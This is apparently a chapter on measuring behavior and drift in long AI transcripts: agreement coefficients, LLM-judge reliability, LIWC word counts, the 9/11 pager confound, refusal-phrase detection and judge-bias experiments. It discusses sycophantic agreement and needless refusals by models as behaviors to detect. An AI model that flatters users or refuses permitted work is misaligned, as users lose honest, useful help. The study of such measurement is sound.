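Many judges rate replies from 1 to 5, and a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha accounts for this with a distance function, which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts. The nominal function counts every mismatch as 1, so it suits labels with no order. The interval function uses the squared difference between the two ratings.

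The ordinal function assumes only that the ratings have an order. It measures the distance between two ratings by the number of labels between them in the pool, plus half the labels for the two ratings themselves. In one of Krippendorff's examples, coders used 1 nine times, 2 thirteen times and 3 ten times. The distance from 1 to 2 is half of 9 plus half of 13, or 11. The distance from 1 to 3 is half of 9, plus all of 13, plus half of 10, or 22.5. Alpha squares these distances to 121 and about 506, so the larger disagreement counts about four times as much.

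That example has four coders and twelve items, and most of the disagreements are between neighboring ratings. Alpha is 0.74 with the nominal function, 0.82 with the ordinal one and 0.85 with the interval one. Researchers should therefore choose the function before seeing the results, and report which one they used.

Seven of the 48 possible labels in the example are missing. Alpha accounts for missing labels by weighting the pairs of labels within each item. An item with m labels yields m × (m − 1) ordered pairs, each weighted by 1 / (m − 1), so every label counts once whether the item had two coders or four. An item with only one label is excluded. This is convenient for long transcripts, because each coder can read a different but overlapping part. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure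 largely because it works with any number of coders, any type of scale and incomplete data.

According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, Krippendorff advises treating labels as reliable in most cases if alpha is at least 0.8 and rejecting them if it is below 0.667. He sets a stricter standard where a mistake could endanger someone's life. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.8 threshold to his 1980 remark that, in content analysis, correlations between hand-coded variables tended not to reach significance when reliability was lower. Random labeling mistakes obscure real relationships, so a researcher with unreliable labels will mostly fail to detect them. The rule came with the caveat that the disagreement must be random, because patterned disagreement can strengthen a correlation or create one. Later users often dropped this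 caveat.

### The dispute over rare behaviors

In the worked example, agreement was 94% in both cases, but alpha was 0.88 in one and 0.37 in the other. Critics of alpha and kappa regard this as a flaw. If two coders each catch 97% of sycophantic turns and correctly pass 97% of the others, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 94% of turns however common sycophancy is. The expected result is the 47–47–6 split if half the turns are sycophantic, and the 2–92–6 split if 2% are. The coders are equally skilled in both cases, so alpha seems to be lower in the second only because of the transcript they were given.

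*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes an extreme case. The benchmark RewardBench contains pairs of answers, one better than the other, and its standard loader always puts the better one in position A, so the correct label is always A. A judge that picks A 95% of the time is right 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0, as it is for every other judge. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

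One remedy is to fix chance agreement at 50%, as if each coder tossed a coin, which gives both worked cases a score of 0.88 but also gives a high score to a coder who answers no to every turn without reading it. If the two real coders each flagged 5 turns in the rare case, this third coder would agree with either of them on 95 turns, more than the two agree on with each other. The third coder's coin-toss coefficient would be 0.90, while kappa would be 0. Similarly, when every correct answer on RewardBench is in position A, the labels can't be used to distinguish a judge that reads the answers from one that always picks A.

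The defenders of alpha have the better argument about how far the labels can be trusted. If coders have 97% sensitivity and specificity, about 97% of their flags are correct when half the turns are sycophantic, but only about 40% are correct when 2% of turns are. The top row of the coincidence table shows a similar problem without any assumptions about the coders' skill. In the rare case, when one coder says yes, the other agrees only 4 times out of 10.

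Alpha is a poor measure of the coders' skill, as its critics say, and this matters for drift. If sycophancy rose from 2% of turns to 20%, the same coders' kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.83 even if their error rates stayed the same. A difference in alpha or kappa between early and late turns therefore does not show that labeling got better or worse. To tell whether it did, researchers need the sensitivity and specificity for each period, or at least the full table of how often both coders said yes, both said no, or they disagreed.

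Alpha is also unstable when a behavior is rare. If the coders had both said yes on two of the six turns where they disagreed, alpha would have been 0.65 instead of 0.37. The same change in the common case would have raised it only from 0.88 to 0.92. Researchers can make the estimate more stable by adding turns that are likely to show the behavior, but they need to report doing so, because the resulting alpha describes the enriched sample and not the original transcripts.

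### How closely LLM judges match people

We can hardly expect a judge to agree with people more than people agree with one another. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports human agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which raters compare two chatbots' answers to a pair of linked questions and choose the better chatbot or a tie. On the 761 comparisons with at least two human ratings, raters matched the majority vote 82.7% of the time, but alpha between them was only 0.478.

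Chance is only part of the reason for this gap. Only two people rated 599 of the 761 comparisons, so each person's own vote was presumably half of the "majority". If a split pair counts as one match and one miss, 82.7% would mean that two people gave the same answer only about 65% of the time. The low alpha probably reflects real differences in taste. On another benchmark, experts' ratings of whether news summaries were factually consistent had an alpha of 0.80, but their ratings of relevance had an alpha of 0.40. Agreement between experts and crowdworkers did not exceed 0.25 on any of the four qualities they rated, so "agreement with humans" depends a good deal on who the raters are.

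Haldar and Hockenmaier also ran each of three judges three times with the same prompt and settings. On MT-Bench, alpha between a judge's runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Alpha between Qwen 3 and human raters was 0.43, not far below the 0.478 between human raters.

These are fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers left some randomness in their output. When Norman and colleagues set the randomness to zero and also tested newer models, alpha between repeated runs on MT-Bench averaged 0.94. But making a judge repeatable does not make it more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling for a task on errors in summaries, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell slightly for all three judges. Taking the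 majority verdict of three runs with random sampling raised it by 1 to 2.5 points.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, more clearly separated a judge's consistency between runs from its agreement with human scores. They had GPT-4o score answers five times each, with a detailed rubric and a reference answer in the prompt. Alpha between the five runs was 0.91, and the average score correlated 0.67 with human scores. Without the scoring criteria and the reference answer, alpha was still 0.90, but the correlation fell to 0.49.

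*Reliability without Validity* is the largest of these studies, with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges' rate of agreement with human labels was 34 to 41 points higher than their kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, and matched the human labels 85% of the time.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance seems to explain only a small part of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so a match rate of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The match rate leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to ties, which judges may handle badly or which may be hard to call. A reader who sees "85% agreement" still has reason to be wary, and to ask which items were left out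 as well as whether the figure allows for chance.

Agreement also depended heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench but 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels concern objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Good agreement on one kind of judgment is weak evidence of good agreement on another, so a judge of sycophancy needs its own validation study.

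*CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about change within a conversation. The researchers used language models to generate 15,727 conversations in which a user repeatedly asks for revisions to a short text such as an email or a tweet. They compared labels from Gemini 3 Flash with the majority vote of three human annotators. Kappa was 0.888 for whether the tone had drifted and 0.930 for whether it had drifted toward casual or formal. Alpha among the annotators was 0.763 and 0.777, respectively.

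These figures are high, but "drift" here means that the user asked for a different tone. Spotting a request like "rewrite this more casually" is much easier than noticing that a model has slowly become less willing to disagree. Every conversation had six turns, so the study could not test whether a judge is less accurate at turn 150. The annotators also started from another model's labels and corrected them, so any mistake they all overlooked would count as agreement. A majority vote removes some individual slips and is easier to match than a single person's labels, so the judge's higher score does not mean it was better than the annotators.

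The frequency of tone changes also helped raise kappa. About 60% of the steps from one turn to the next were requests for a new tone, and at that rate a kappa of 0.888 corresponds to about 95% raw agreement. If the judge made mistakes equally often on a behavior that appeared in 2% of turns, its kappa would be about 0.39.

### Shared mistakes and pooled figures

Coders can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If none of them can follow the proof in the earlier example, they may all label the model's reply late in the transcript, "Yes, your proof holds", as honest agreement. A vague rubric can also mislead all of them. Adding an LLM judge will not expose the mistake if the judge gets the same instructions and makes the same mistake.

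Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and found that a judge can make the same error consistently. The small model Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.99 between repeated runs, the highest of any judge they tested for consistency, but it also had the strongest preference based on an answer's position. Its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Repeating the same prompt could not have revealed this bias, because it recurred across runs.

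Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to test how coders' mistakes affect a classifier. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the coders' mistakes were random, the network scored worse against the corrupted labels than against the true ones, because it had learned to ignore much of the noise. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its apparent accuracy could be higher than its real accuracy. This happened even when kappa between coders was above 0.8, if the data and the labels were only weakly related. An embedding classifier trained on hand labels can learn its coders' biases in the same way. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one coder's labels predict the other's on the items where they disagree. A correlation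 means that the disagreement has a pattern, but the absence of a correlation does not prove that the disagreement is random.

Position-dependent error is the most worrying kind in a study of drift, and a pooled agreement rate can hide it just as pooled accuracy can. Suppose a judge agrees with a human coder on 95% of 900 early turns and 60% of 100 late ones. The pooled rate is 91.5%, which looks excellent even though the late labels are close to useless. If yes and no are equally common in both periods, kappa is 0.90 for the early turns and 0.20 for the late ones, but the overall value is 0.83, which passes the 0.8 threshold.

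Pooling early and late turns can also produce a high kappa when coders agree only by chance within each period. For example, two coders who expect sycophancy to grow might label the turns without reading them, each flagging a random 10% of early turns and a random 90% of late ones. Kappa would be 0 within each period. The coders would still agree on 82% of all turns, and if the periods were equally long, their pooled kappa would be 0.64. That value would reflect only their shared belief about when sycophancy happens, which the study is supposed to test.

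Calculating agreement separately for blocks of turns, such as 1–50, 51–100 and 101–150, avoids both problems, but the sample needs enough turns from each period. A random 200 of the 1,000 turns above would include only about 20 late ones, and an agreement rate of 60% based on 20 turns has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Taking 100 turns from each period would reduce the late margin to about 10 points, or somewhat more if many of the turns come from the same transcripts. It also helps to report which way the judge and the human disagree. If the judge alone labels the turn sycophantic in most late disagreements but in only half of the early ones, the judge is probably applying a looser definition of sycophancy to late turns.

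### Agreement on where a behavior begins and ends

Coders who label one turn at a time may miss behavior that develops over a longer stretch. For example, a model might stop challenging a bad proof so gradually that no single reply marks the change. Researchers can instead give coders the whole transcript and ask them to mark where the behavior starts and stops, which is called unitizing. The usual agreement coefficients don't fit this task well because, as *Analysis of Inter-Rater Reliability Data* explains, they assume that the items exist before coding begins and are the same for every coder.

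Suppose one coder marks turns 80 to 119 of a 150-turn transcript as sycophantic, and another marks turns 95 to 119. Scored turn by turn, they agree on 135 turns, or 90%, and alpha is about 0.71. Two coders who disagreed about 15 scattered turns could get the same figures, but these two agree that there was a single episode ending at turn 119 and disagree only about when it began. Turn-by-turn alpha also treats their work as 150 separate decisions, although each coder mainly chose a start and an end.

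*Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) adapts alpha to continuous material such as speeches, interviews and streams of messages. Unitizing alpha still compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it uses the lengths of text where coders' markings overlap or differ instead of counting predefined items. It can also account for the label each stretch receives, such as when one coder calls a passage flattery and the other calls it agreement. Researchers have to choose whether to measure length in turns or words. If they use words, one very long reply can dominate the result.

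The gap between the coders' starting points is also worth reporting, because a high unitizing alpha does not show how precisely they located the start of a behavior. In the example the gap is 15 turns. If the model's earlier messages dropped out of its working context at turn 90, one coder would have placed the start before that event and the other after it. The labels would then be too imprecise to show whether losing the messages could have caused the change.

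## Word counts checked against self-reports and human readers

A word count is the one kind of classifier whose reliability needs no test, because the same list applied to the same text always gives the same number. That number may not measure the construct, however, and Hunter and Grant describe a tension between reliability and validity in automated text analysis in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*. For about twenty years, psychologists have compared the counts from one program, LIWC, with people's reports of their own feelings and with human readers' judgments. Their results show which mistakes to expect when counting words in a transcript.

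### How LIWC turns words into scores

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that counts words in categories such as sadness, family and past focus. Human judges decided which words belonged in each category. The 2001 dictionary had about 2,300 words and word stems, and the 2015 one had nearly 6,400 entries, including some emoticons. A word can belong to several categories; "cried" counts toward sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, verbs and past focus. For each category, the program divides the number of matches by the number of words in the text. "She cried all the way home on Monday" has eight words, so it scores 12.5% for both sadness and negative emotion.

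The program mostly ignores context. The 2015 version counts "like" as an emotion word only in phrases such as "I like", but exceptions of this kind are rare. *Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries* (Tov, Ng and colleagues, 2013) points out that "I had a really good time" and "I didn't have a good time" count equally as positive emotion.

LIWC's makers originally supported its validity with correlations between its scores and judges' ratings of the same texts. McDonnell, Owen and Bantum (2020), in *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, object that a correlation shows whether two measures vary together, not whether the program picks out the right words. If a program flagged three times as many words as it should in every text, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the judges' ratings.

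### Emotion words and reported feelings

Kahn, Tobin and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*, tested the word counts more directly by varying the emotion and checking whether the scores changed. In one experiment people wrote about sad or amusing memories, and in two others they responded to film clips meant to make them sad or amused. The counts differed between the conditions as expected.

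This is good evidence that the counts respond to what people write about, but someone describing a sad film needs sad words whatever they feel. According to Tov and colleagues, positive words in these experiments correlated with how amused people said they were after a comedy clip, but not with their general positive mood. After a sad clip, negative words did not correlate significantly with reported sadness or negative mood. Kahn and colleagues concluded that LIWC is valid for the verbal expression of emotion, which is a narrower claim than saying it measures emotion itself.

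Tov and colleagues ran two diary studies with students in Singapore. In the first, 206 students described one good and one bad event every day for three weeks, in about nine words each, and rated their emotions. Students who used more negative words reported more sadness and more anger (correlations of .32 for both). Positive words correlated more weakly with positive emotion (.19). In the second study, 139 students described events twice a week for eight weeks. Negative words still correlated with reported anger (.30) and sadness (.21), but the correlation for positive words fell to .05. Words in LIWC's narrower sadness category did not correlate with reported sadness in either study. Tov and colleagues suspect that two entries a week were too few to represent the students' feelings.

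These correlations compare one student with another over several weeks, but a study of drift needs a score that follows changes within one speaker. *The Language of Well-Being* reports a test of whether LIWC scores do this. For about a week, 185 students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and they rated their emotions four times a day. The researchers matched 1,579 sets of ratings with speech from the surrounding three hours. None of LIWC's emotion categories was significantly associated with changes in reported emotion. Observers who listened to the recordings did better, with standardized coefficients of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. The number of words a student spoke also predicted positive emotion (0.20).

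The comparison somewhat favors the observers, because they could hear tone of voice and LIWC had only about 177 words to analyze each time. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, removed the advantage of hearing tone of voice by using Facebook posts. In four studies with a total of 311 people, emotion words in the posts neither predicted how people felt nor followed from it. Human judges' ratings of the posts did predict how people felt, so the posts contained information that the word counts did not capture.

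More data would not necessarily help. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, emotion words correlated significantly with a standard questionnaire on positive and negative emotion, but only at about 0.1 to 0.2. When Kross and colleagues simulated larger and larger numbers of observations, significant relationships appeared, but in three of their six models the relationship ran opposite to what theory predicts. In a large archive of transcripts, a lexicon score could therefore show a highly significant trend in the wrong direction.

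### Emotion words and human readers

McDonnell and colleagues tested whether readers would agree that the words LIWC flags express emotion. They used 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. Trained coders had already marked the emotional words. LIWC 2015 had a sensitivity of 0.904 and a specificity of 0.955, but the coders had marked only 27% of the words it flagged as emotional.

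The program's false alarms outnumbered its correct matches by almost three to one because emotional words are rare. The coders marked 1.8% of all words as emotional, and the program flagged about nine-tenths of those. It also flagged 4.5% of the other 98.2%, for a total of 6.1% of the text.

The coding rules may exaggerate the problem. When a sentence expressed emotion, the coders marked the word that captured it most acutely, so LIWC may not have been credited with detecting other emotional words in the same sentence. *The Language of Well-Being* cites a more lenient check, in which three people read 1,000 uses of LIWC emotion words in context and judged that about 30% did not convey the intended emotion. Removing ambiguous words from the dictionary reduced these errors by about 23%.

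Adding words has the opposite effect. Between the 2001 and 2015 versions, sensitivity rose from 0.86 to 0.90, while the share of flagged words that were truly emotional fell from 33% to 27%. Researchers who extend a lexicon to catch every example they can think of should expect the same trade-off.

With this many false alarms, a word count is a poor measure of change. If the women had doubled their use of emotional words, from 1.8% to 3.6% of the text, LIWC's figure would have risen from about 6.1% to 7.6%. A drop in specificity from 0.955 to 0.940 would have produced nearly the same rise with no change in their use of emotional words. The support group was also an unusually emotional setting. In a coding session where only 0.3% of words were emotional, about 6% of the flagged words would be correct at the same error rates.

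### The angry pagers of September 11

The best-known false trend in this literature comes from messages sent to pagers in the United States on September 11, 2001, which WikiLeaks later published. In 2010 the psychologists Back, Küfner and Egloff ran LIWC on messages to more than 85,000 pagers and averaged the share of anger words over half-hour windows. The share rose all day, and the online tutorial *Emotions in pagers after 9/11* quotes their conclusion that people "steadily became angrier".

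Cynthia Pury, a psychologist who studies courage, downloaded the same messages to look for examples of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, she opened them in a spreadsheet, which showed each message on its own line, whereas LIWC had given only totals. She soon noticed one message repeated thousands of times. It was an automated instruction to reboot a machine, and it included the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC counts as an anger word.

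Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, found 16,624 anger words in the data, of which 5,974 (36%) were in reboot messages sent to a single pager. The first of these messages arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. they had leveled off at about 550 an hour. Total traffic was declining by then, so their share of it grew, reaching one message in six in the last five minutes of the data. The correlation between time of day and anger words per message was .84 with the reboot messages included and .20 without them.

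Even when Pury excluded the reboot messages, people used about twice as many anger words per message after the first attack as before it (.039 against .019). But there was no significant trend after the attack, so the true pattern was a single increase, which the automated messages had made look like a steady rise.

Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) replied the same year in *Automatic or the people?*, whose subtitle includes "lessons learned for the analysis of large digital data sets".

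### Tool output, quotations and boilerplate

Like the pager data, a coding agent's transcript mixes sources. It contains the model's own sentences alongside test results, server logs and file contents, where words such as "critical", "fatal" and "killed" are technical terms. Suppose that early in a session the model writes 1,000 words, 10 of them negative, and its tools return 1,000 words of logs, 40 of them negative. Negative words make up 2.5% of the total. Later the model writes 500 words, 5 of them negative, and the tools return 4,500 words, 180 of them negative. The overall rate has risen by almost half, to 3.7%, but the model's own rate is 1% in both periods.

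Counting only the messages that the model wrote fixes this example, but it still includes text that the model copies into its replies, such as an error message or a sentence from the user's draft. A model that writes "your draft calls the results 'brilliant', which is too strong" uses a praise word while criticizing. Boilerplate also causes errors. If an operator requires every reply to a billing question to end with an apology, the apology rate will rise and fall with the number of billing questions.

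Pury recommends treating each message as a unit, reading samples of every keyword in context and looking for false positives that repeat. For a transcript, it would also help to list how much each word contributes to the trend, then recalculate the trend without the largest contributor. Dropping "critical" would have been enough to reveal the problem with the pager result. Researchers should still read repeated phrases before deleting them, because a model that has started apologizing in every reply without being told to may be showing the drift they are looking for.

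### Which criticisms apply to language models

Much of the evidence against LIWC concerns the gap between what people write and what they feel. That gap matters less when researchers are measuring a property of the text, such as how much praise a model's replies contain. They don't need to know whether the model feels admiration, so a weak correlation between word counts and reported mood doesn't undermine a praise lexicon, though it would count against using emotion words as evidence of a model's inner states.

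The comparisons with human readers do apply, because they test whether a count captures what is in the text. This includes the Facebook studies by Kross and colleagues, where judges and program had the same posts. Several kinds of mistake carry over directly:

- **Negation.** "This is not a great solution" contains a praise word. If a model becomes more critical late in a session but phrases its criticism politely, a praise lexicon may register an increase in praise.
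- **Word sense.** "Great" can mean "large", as in "a great amount", and "pretty" usually means "fairly". The mix of senses can change when the task does.
- **Topic.** LIWC's positive emotion list includes the stem of "friend", so Tov and colleagues' rules for finding bad events skipped entries like "quarreled with a friend". When they allowed for this, the share of events that counted as bad ones involving friends rose from 1.3% to 3.0% in the first study.
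- **Length.** Many researchers flag a reply if it contains any match, so a long reply has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If accidental matches occur once in 5,000 words, they will affect about 2% of 100-word replies and 18% of 1,000-word replies.

Dividing by the number of words removes the last problem but makes the scores of short replies noisy. One match in a nine-word reply gives a score of 11%, and averaging the scores of all replies gives that reply as much weight as one of a thousand words. Dividing the total matches by the total words over a block of turns gives a steadier score.

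### Detecting a change without identifying it

Word features can help detect change even when they are poor measures of any particular behavior. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used them to detect when a company has replaced the model behind its service without announcing it. They generated thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets with five older OpenAI models and scored each text on features such as word count, long words, sentiment and several LIWC scores. They then compared sets of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests for any difference between two distributions, including in spread or shape.

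Word count, the simplest feature, was the most sensitive. With 11,000 texts in each set, it alone detected a difference in 97% of comparisons when only 3% of the texts differed. Sentiment, the next most sensitive, detected the difference every time when 5% of the texts differed. As a check, Dima and colleagues split each model's output in half and compared the halves using a measure of how predictable the text was. They correctly found no significant difference for any of the five models.

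Another of their experiments shows how little a detected change can reveal. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 imaginary book reviews under its normal instructions. For a second set, they added a line telling the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and for a third set they replaced "darkest and saddest" with "brightest and happiest". They scored the reviews from −1 to 1 with VADER, a sentiment lexicon with a few added rules. The average was 0.584 with the normal instructions, 0.420 with the "saddest" line and 0.480 with the "happiest" one.

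The test detected both changes with near certainty, but both lines lowered the score. The scores alone would suggest that the "happiest" line had made the reviews gloomier. But the three sample reviews that Dima and colleagues print each warmly recommend a gothic novel, in language full of haunting, secrets and crumbling mansions. VADER may have been scoring the plots of the invented books as much as the reviewers' opinions of them.

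A researcher could use such a test to flag drift in long transcripts, but it would raise too many false alarms. Dima and colleagues gave every model the same requests, while the requests in a real conversation change, and replies to different requests will differ in length and vocabulary even if the model's behavior is constant. The turns of one transcript are also not independent, so the test would make differences look more certain than they are.

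LIWC's ready-made scores for psychological traits can also be hard to interpret. Its Clout score, one of the features in the study, is meant to reflect social status. It is based on five studies in which higher-ranking people used "I" less and "we" and "you" more. A chat model explaining how to install software will use "you" often whatever its manner toward the user, so a rise in Clout could mean only that the user had started asking for instructions.

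### Refusal phrases

AI researchers rely on word matching most often to detect refusals. They search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and count any reply that contains one as a refusal. The phrase lists can be broad. The one in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't" and "I do not", which also occur in many helpful answers, so the researchers had people review the results.

Recent comparisons with human labels give mixed results. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a common list of 31 phrases on replies from 32 models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat cyber defenders, tested a set of patterns on its own data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with WildGuard, a model trained to recognize refusals, on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals. *You Shouldn't Have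 Asked* (2026) tested only an LLM judge.

| Study | Replies | Phrase list against people | Model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | 77.5%, kappa 0.54 | 90.0%, kappa 0.80 |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 200 | 80.0%, kappa 0.60 | not tested |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | XSTest replies on which annotators agreed | 90.0%, kappa 0.80 | 96.3%, kappa 0.93 |
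| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 100 | not tested | 95.0%, kappa 0.86 |

Models beat phrase lists in both direct comparisons. The XSTest figures probably make both methods look better than they are, because they exclude the hardest cases, the replies on which people disagree.

One phrase list undercounted refusals and the other overcounted them. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language, and wrongly flagged about 4 of the 106 other replies. Its Youden's J was therefore about 0.53, so a true fall of 20 points in the refusal rate would appear as a fall of about 10.5 points. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the list flagged 50% of replies, more than the annotators did. The paper calls its refusal rates upper bounds and says the patterns in the data remain directionally valid. The first claim follows from the overcount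 if the sample is representative, but the second also requires the overcount to be similar in the groups compared.

A refusal phrase is a more reliable sign of refusal when it opens the reply. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual reading of 67 replies that its filter had flagged, of which 63 were refusals. All 54 replies that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals, but 4 of the other 13 were not. Those four were substantive answers of roughly 500 to 1,350 characters with the phrase somewhere in the middle. Nearly all the flagged replies came from Llama 3.1. The filter flagged only one reply each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, both mistakenly. Because the audit covered only flagged replies, it could not show how many refusals the filter had missed.

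Errors also vary with a model's style, which is a more serious problem for comparisons. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared phrase matching with LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, on versions of Google's Gemma. For the fine-tuned versions, phrase matching usually gave a higher rate of needless refusals than LlamaGuard-3. For the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, phrase matching gave a lower rate (0.4% against 3.2%). The researchers attribute this to base models not reliably using the stock phrases that phrase matching searches for.

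Even punctuation can create a false difference between models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 writes curly apostrophes, which a pattern typed with straight ones does not match. This affected 134 records from o3 and none from GPT-4o. The researchers converted the apostrophes before matching, because otherwise "I can't" would have counted as a refusal from GPT-4o but not from o3.

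A long conversation could produce a similar difference between early and late turns. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests throughout, at first with stock phrases and later, after adopting the user's casual tone, with phrases like "let's leave that one alone". If the list catches 90% of the early refusals and 40% of the late ones, with a specificity of 0.96 in both periods, the measured rate falls from about 30% to 15%. It would look as if the conversation had weakened the model's safeguards, when only the wording had changed.

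### When a count is valid

Phrase lists work in narrow settings. In *RULE* (2025), which trains models to decline questions about material they are supposed to forget, pattern matching agreed with human labels in over 95% of sampled cases. The matches also served as a training signal, which probably pushed the model toward the listed phrases. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), a study of unanswerable questions, a review of 4,500 records found only four false alarms from a keyword list. But a language model did most of the review, and the study later replaced the list with an LLM-assisted rubric for its main results.

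Counts are most trustworthy when the construct is itself a string or a format. If the operator's instructions forbid a certain word, require valid JSON or limit replies to 100 words, a program can check each reply directly, and a human reader would be no more accurate. The same is true of checking whether a model says "you're absolutely right" more often late in a session. The remaining risks are technical, such as mishandling apostrophes or counting text that the model is quoting. Counts are less trustworthy when researchers treat the phrase as a sign of something broader. A rise in "you're absolutely right" is evidence of sycophancy, for example, only if the user was often wrong.

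*ContextEcho* scores hedging with a lexicon. Word counts for broader behaviors like this need the same checks as any other classifier, against hand-labeled turns from both early and late in the transcript, including turns that contain none of the counted words.

A word list that fails these checks can still help researchers choose which turns to label by hand, because turns that match it usually contain more true cases than the rest. Design-based supervised learning can then correct for the uneven sampling.

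## Experiments on the biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge avoids many of a word list's mistakes because it reads each phrase in context, but its scores can still depend on things unrelated to the behavior being measured, such as a reply's length or its position in the prompt. Agreement with human coders does not show which of these affect the scores, so researchers change one feature of the judge's input and hold the rest constant. The verdict should change if the edit alters the behavior being measured and stay the same otherwise. A judge that responds to irrelevant edits can report drift that did not happen, and one that does not respond to changes in the behavior can miss real drift.

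### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Most experiments cover only irrelevant edits. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both relevant and irrelevant edits on judges that decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only a sentence's tone, clause order or formatting. Others widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, or made it more forceful by deleting a hedge such as "may". Three annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, independently decided whether the edited sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. The study kept an edit only if most annotators' decisions matched its intended effect.

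Seven judges graded every sentence, and the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of the irrelevant edits left the verdict unchanged. At those cutoffs, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of irrelevant edits on average, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. This second rate was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 56.1%, and lowest for Llama 4 Scout, at 9.3%. Strengthening a quantifier, such as turning "some" into "all", changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, compared with only 21% for deleting a hedge.

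This result is worrying because hedging is one of the behaviors researchers track for drift. If a model wrote "this may fix the bug" early in a session and "this fixes the bug" later, most of these judges would probably grade the two claims alike, and the curve would stay flat. However, the judges were rating overclaiming, and they might do much better if asked directly whether a sentence contains a hedge. Most of them are also small, cheap models. The finding is better evidence that a consistent judge can be insensitive than of how today's strongest judges perform.

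In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges answer six yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's replies, including whether each was safe, helpful or a refusal. For 300 requests involving regulated advice or automated decisions, they also had a model rewrite each reply in ten ways meant to preserve its content. They measured how consistent each judge's safety verdicts were across the rewrites using alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, and it ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Command A had the lowest alpha even though its labels matched 98% of the time. It called nearly every reply safe, and when one label is so common, a few disagreements are enough to make alpha low.

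One of the ten rewrites made the reply's endorsement stronger, and another made it more cautious with words like "may" and "seems". Chen, Chen and colleagues treat removing a hedge as a real change in the claim. More cautious financial advice may also be safer, so some of the judges' changed verdicts could have been correct. Translations are a cleaner test. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi version of a reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning.

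### Order

To test for order bias, researchers usually show a judge two replies, ask which is better, then repeat the question with the replies swapped. A judge that picks whichever reply is shown first both times is inconsistent. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran this test on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens (words or parts of words). Outputs in most earlier benchmarks averaged under 500 tokens. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 55.6% of pairs of medical systematic reviews and 46.0% of pairs of creative writing. Kimi-K2.6 was inconsistent on 23.3% and 10.6%, respectively.

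A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on 50% of pairs. The medical dataset appears to contain only 90 pairs, which gives GPT-5.2's figure a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so its verdicts on this task were about as inconsistent as random choices. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) found a similar rate, 55.4%, in 4,656 comparisons by four older open-weight judges. With that many comparisons, chance is not a plausible explanation for a rate above 50%. These judges chose the answer shown first in 77.8% of trials.

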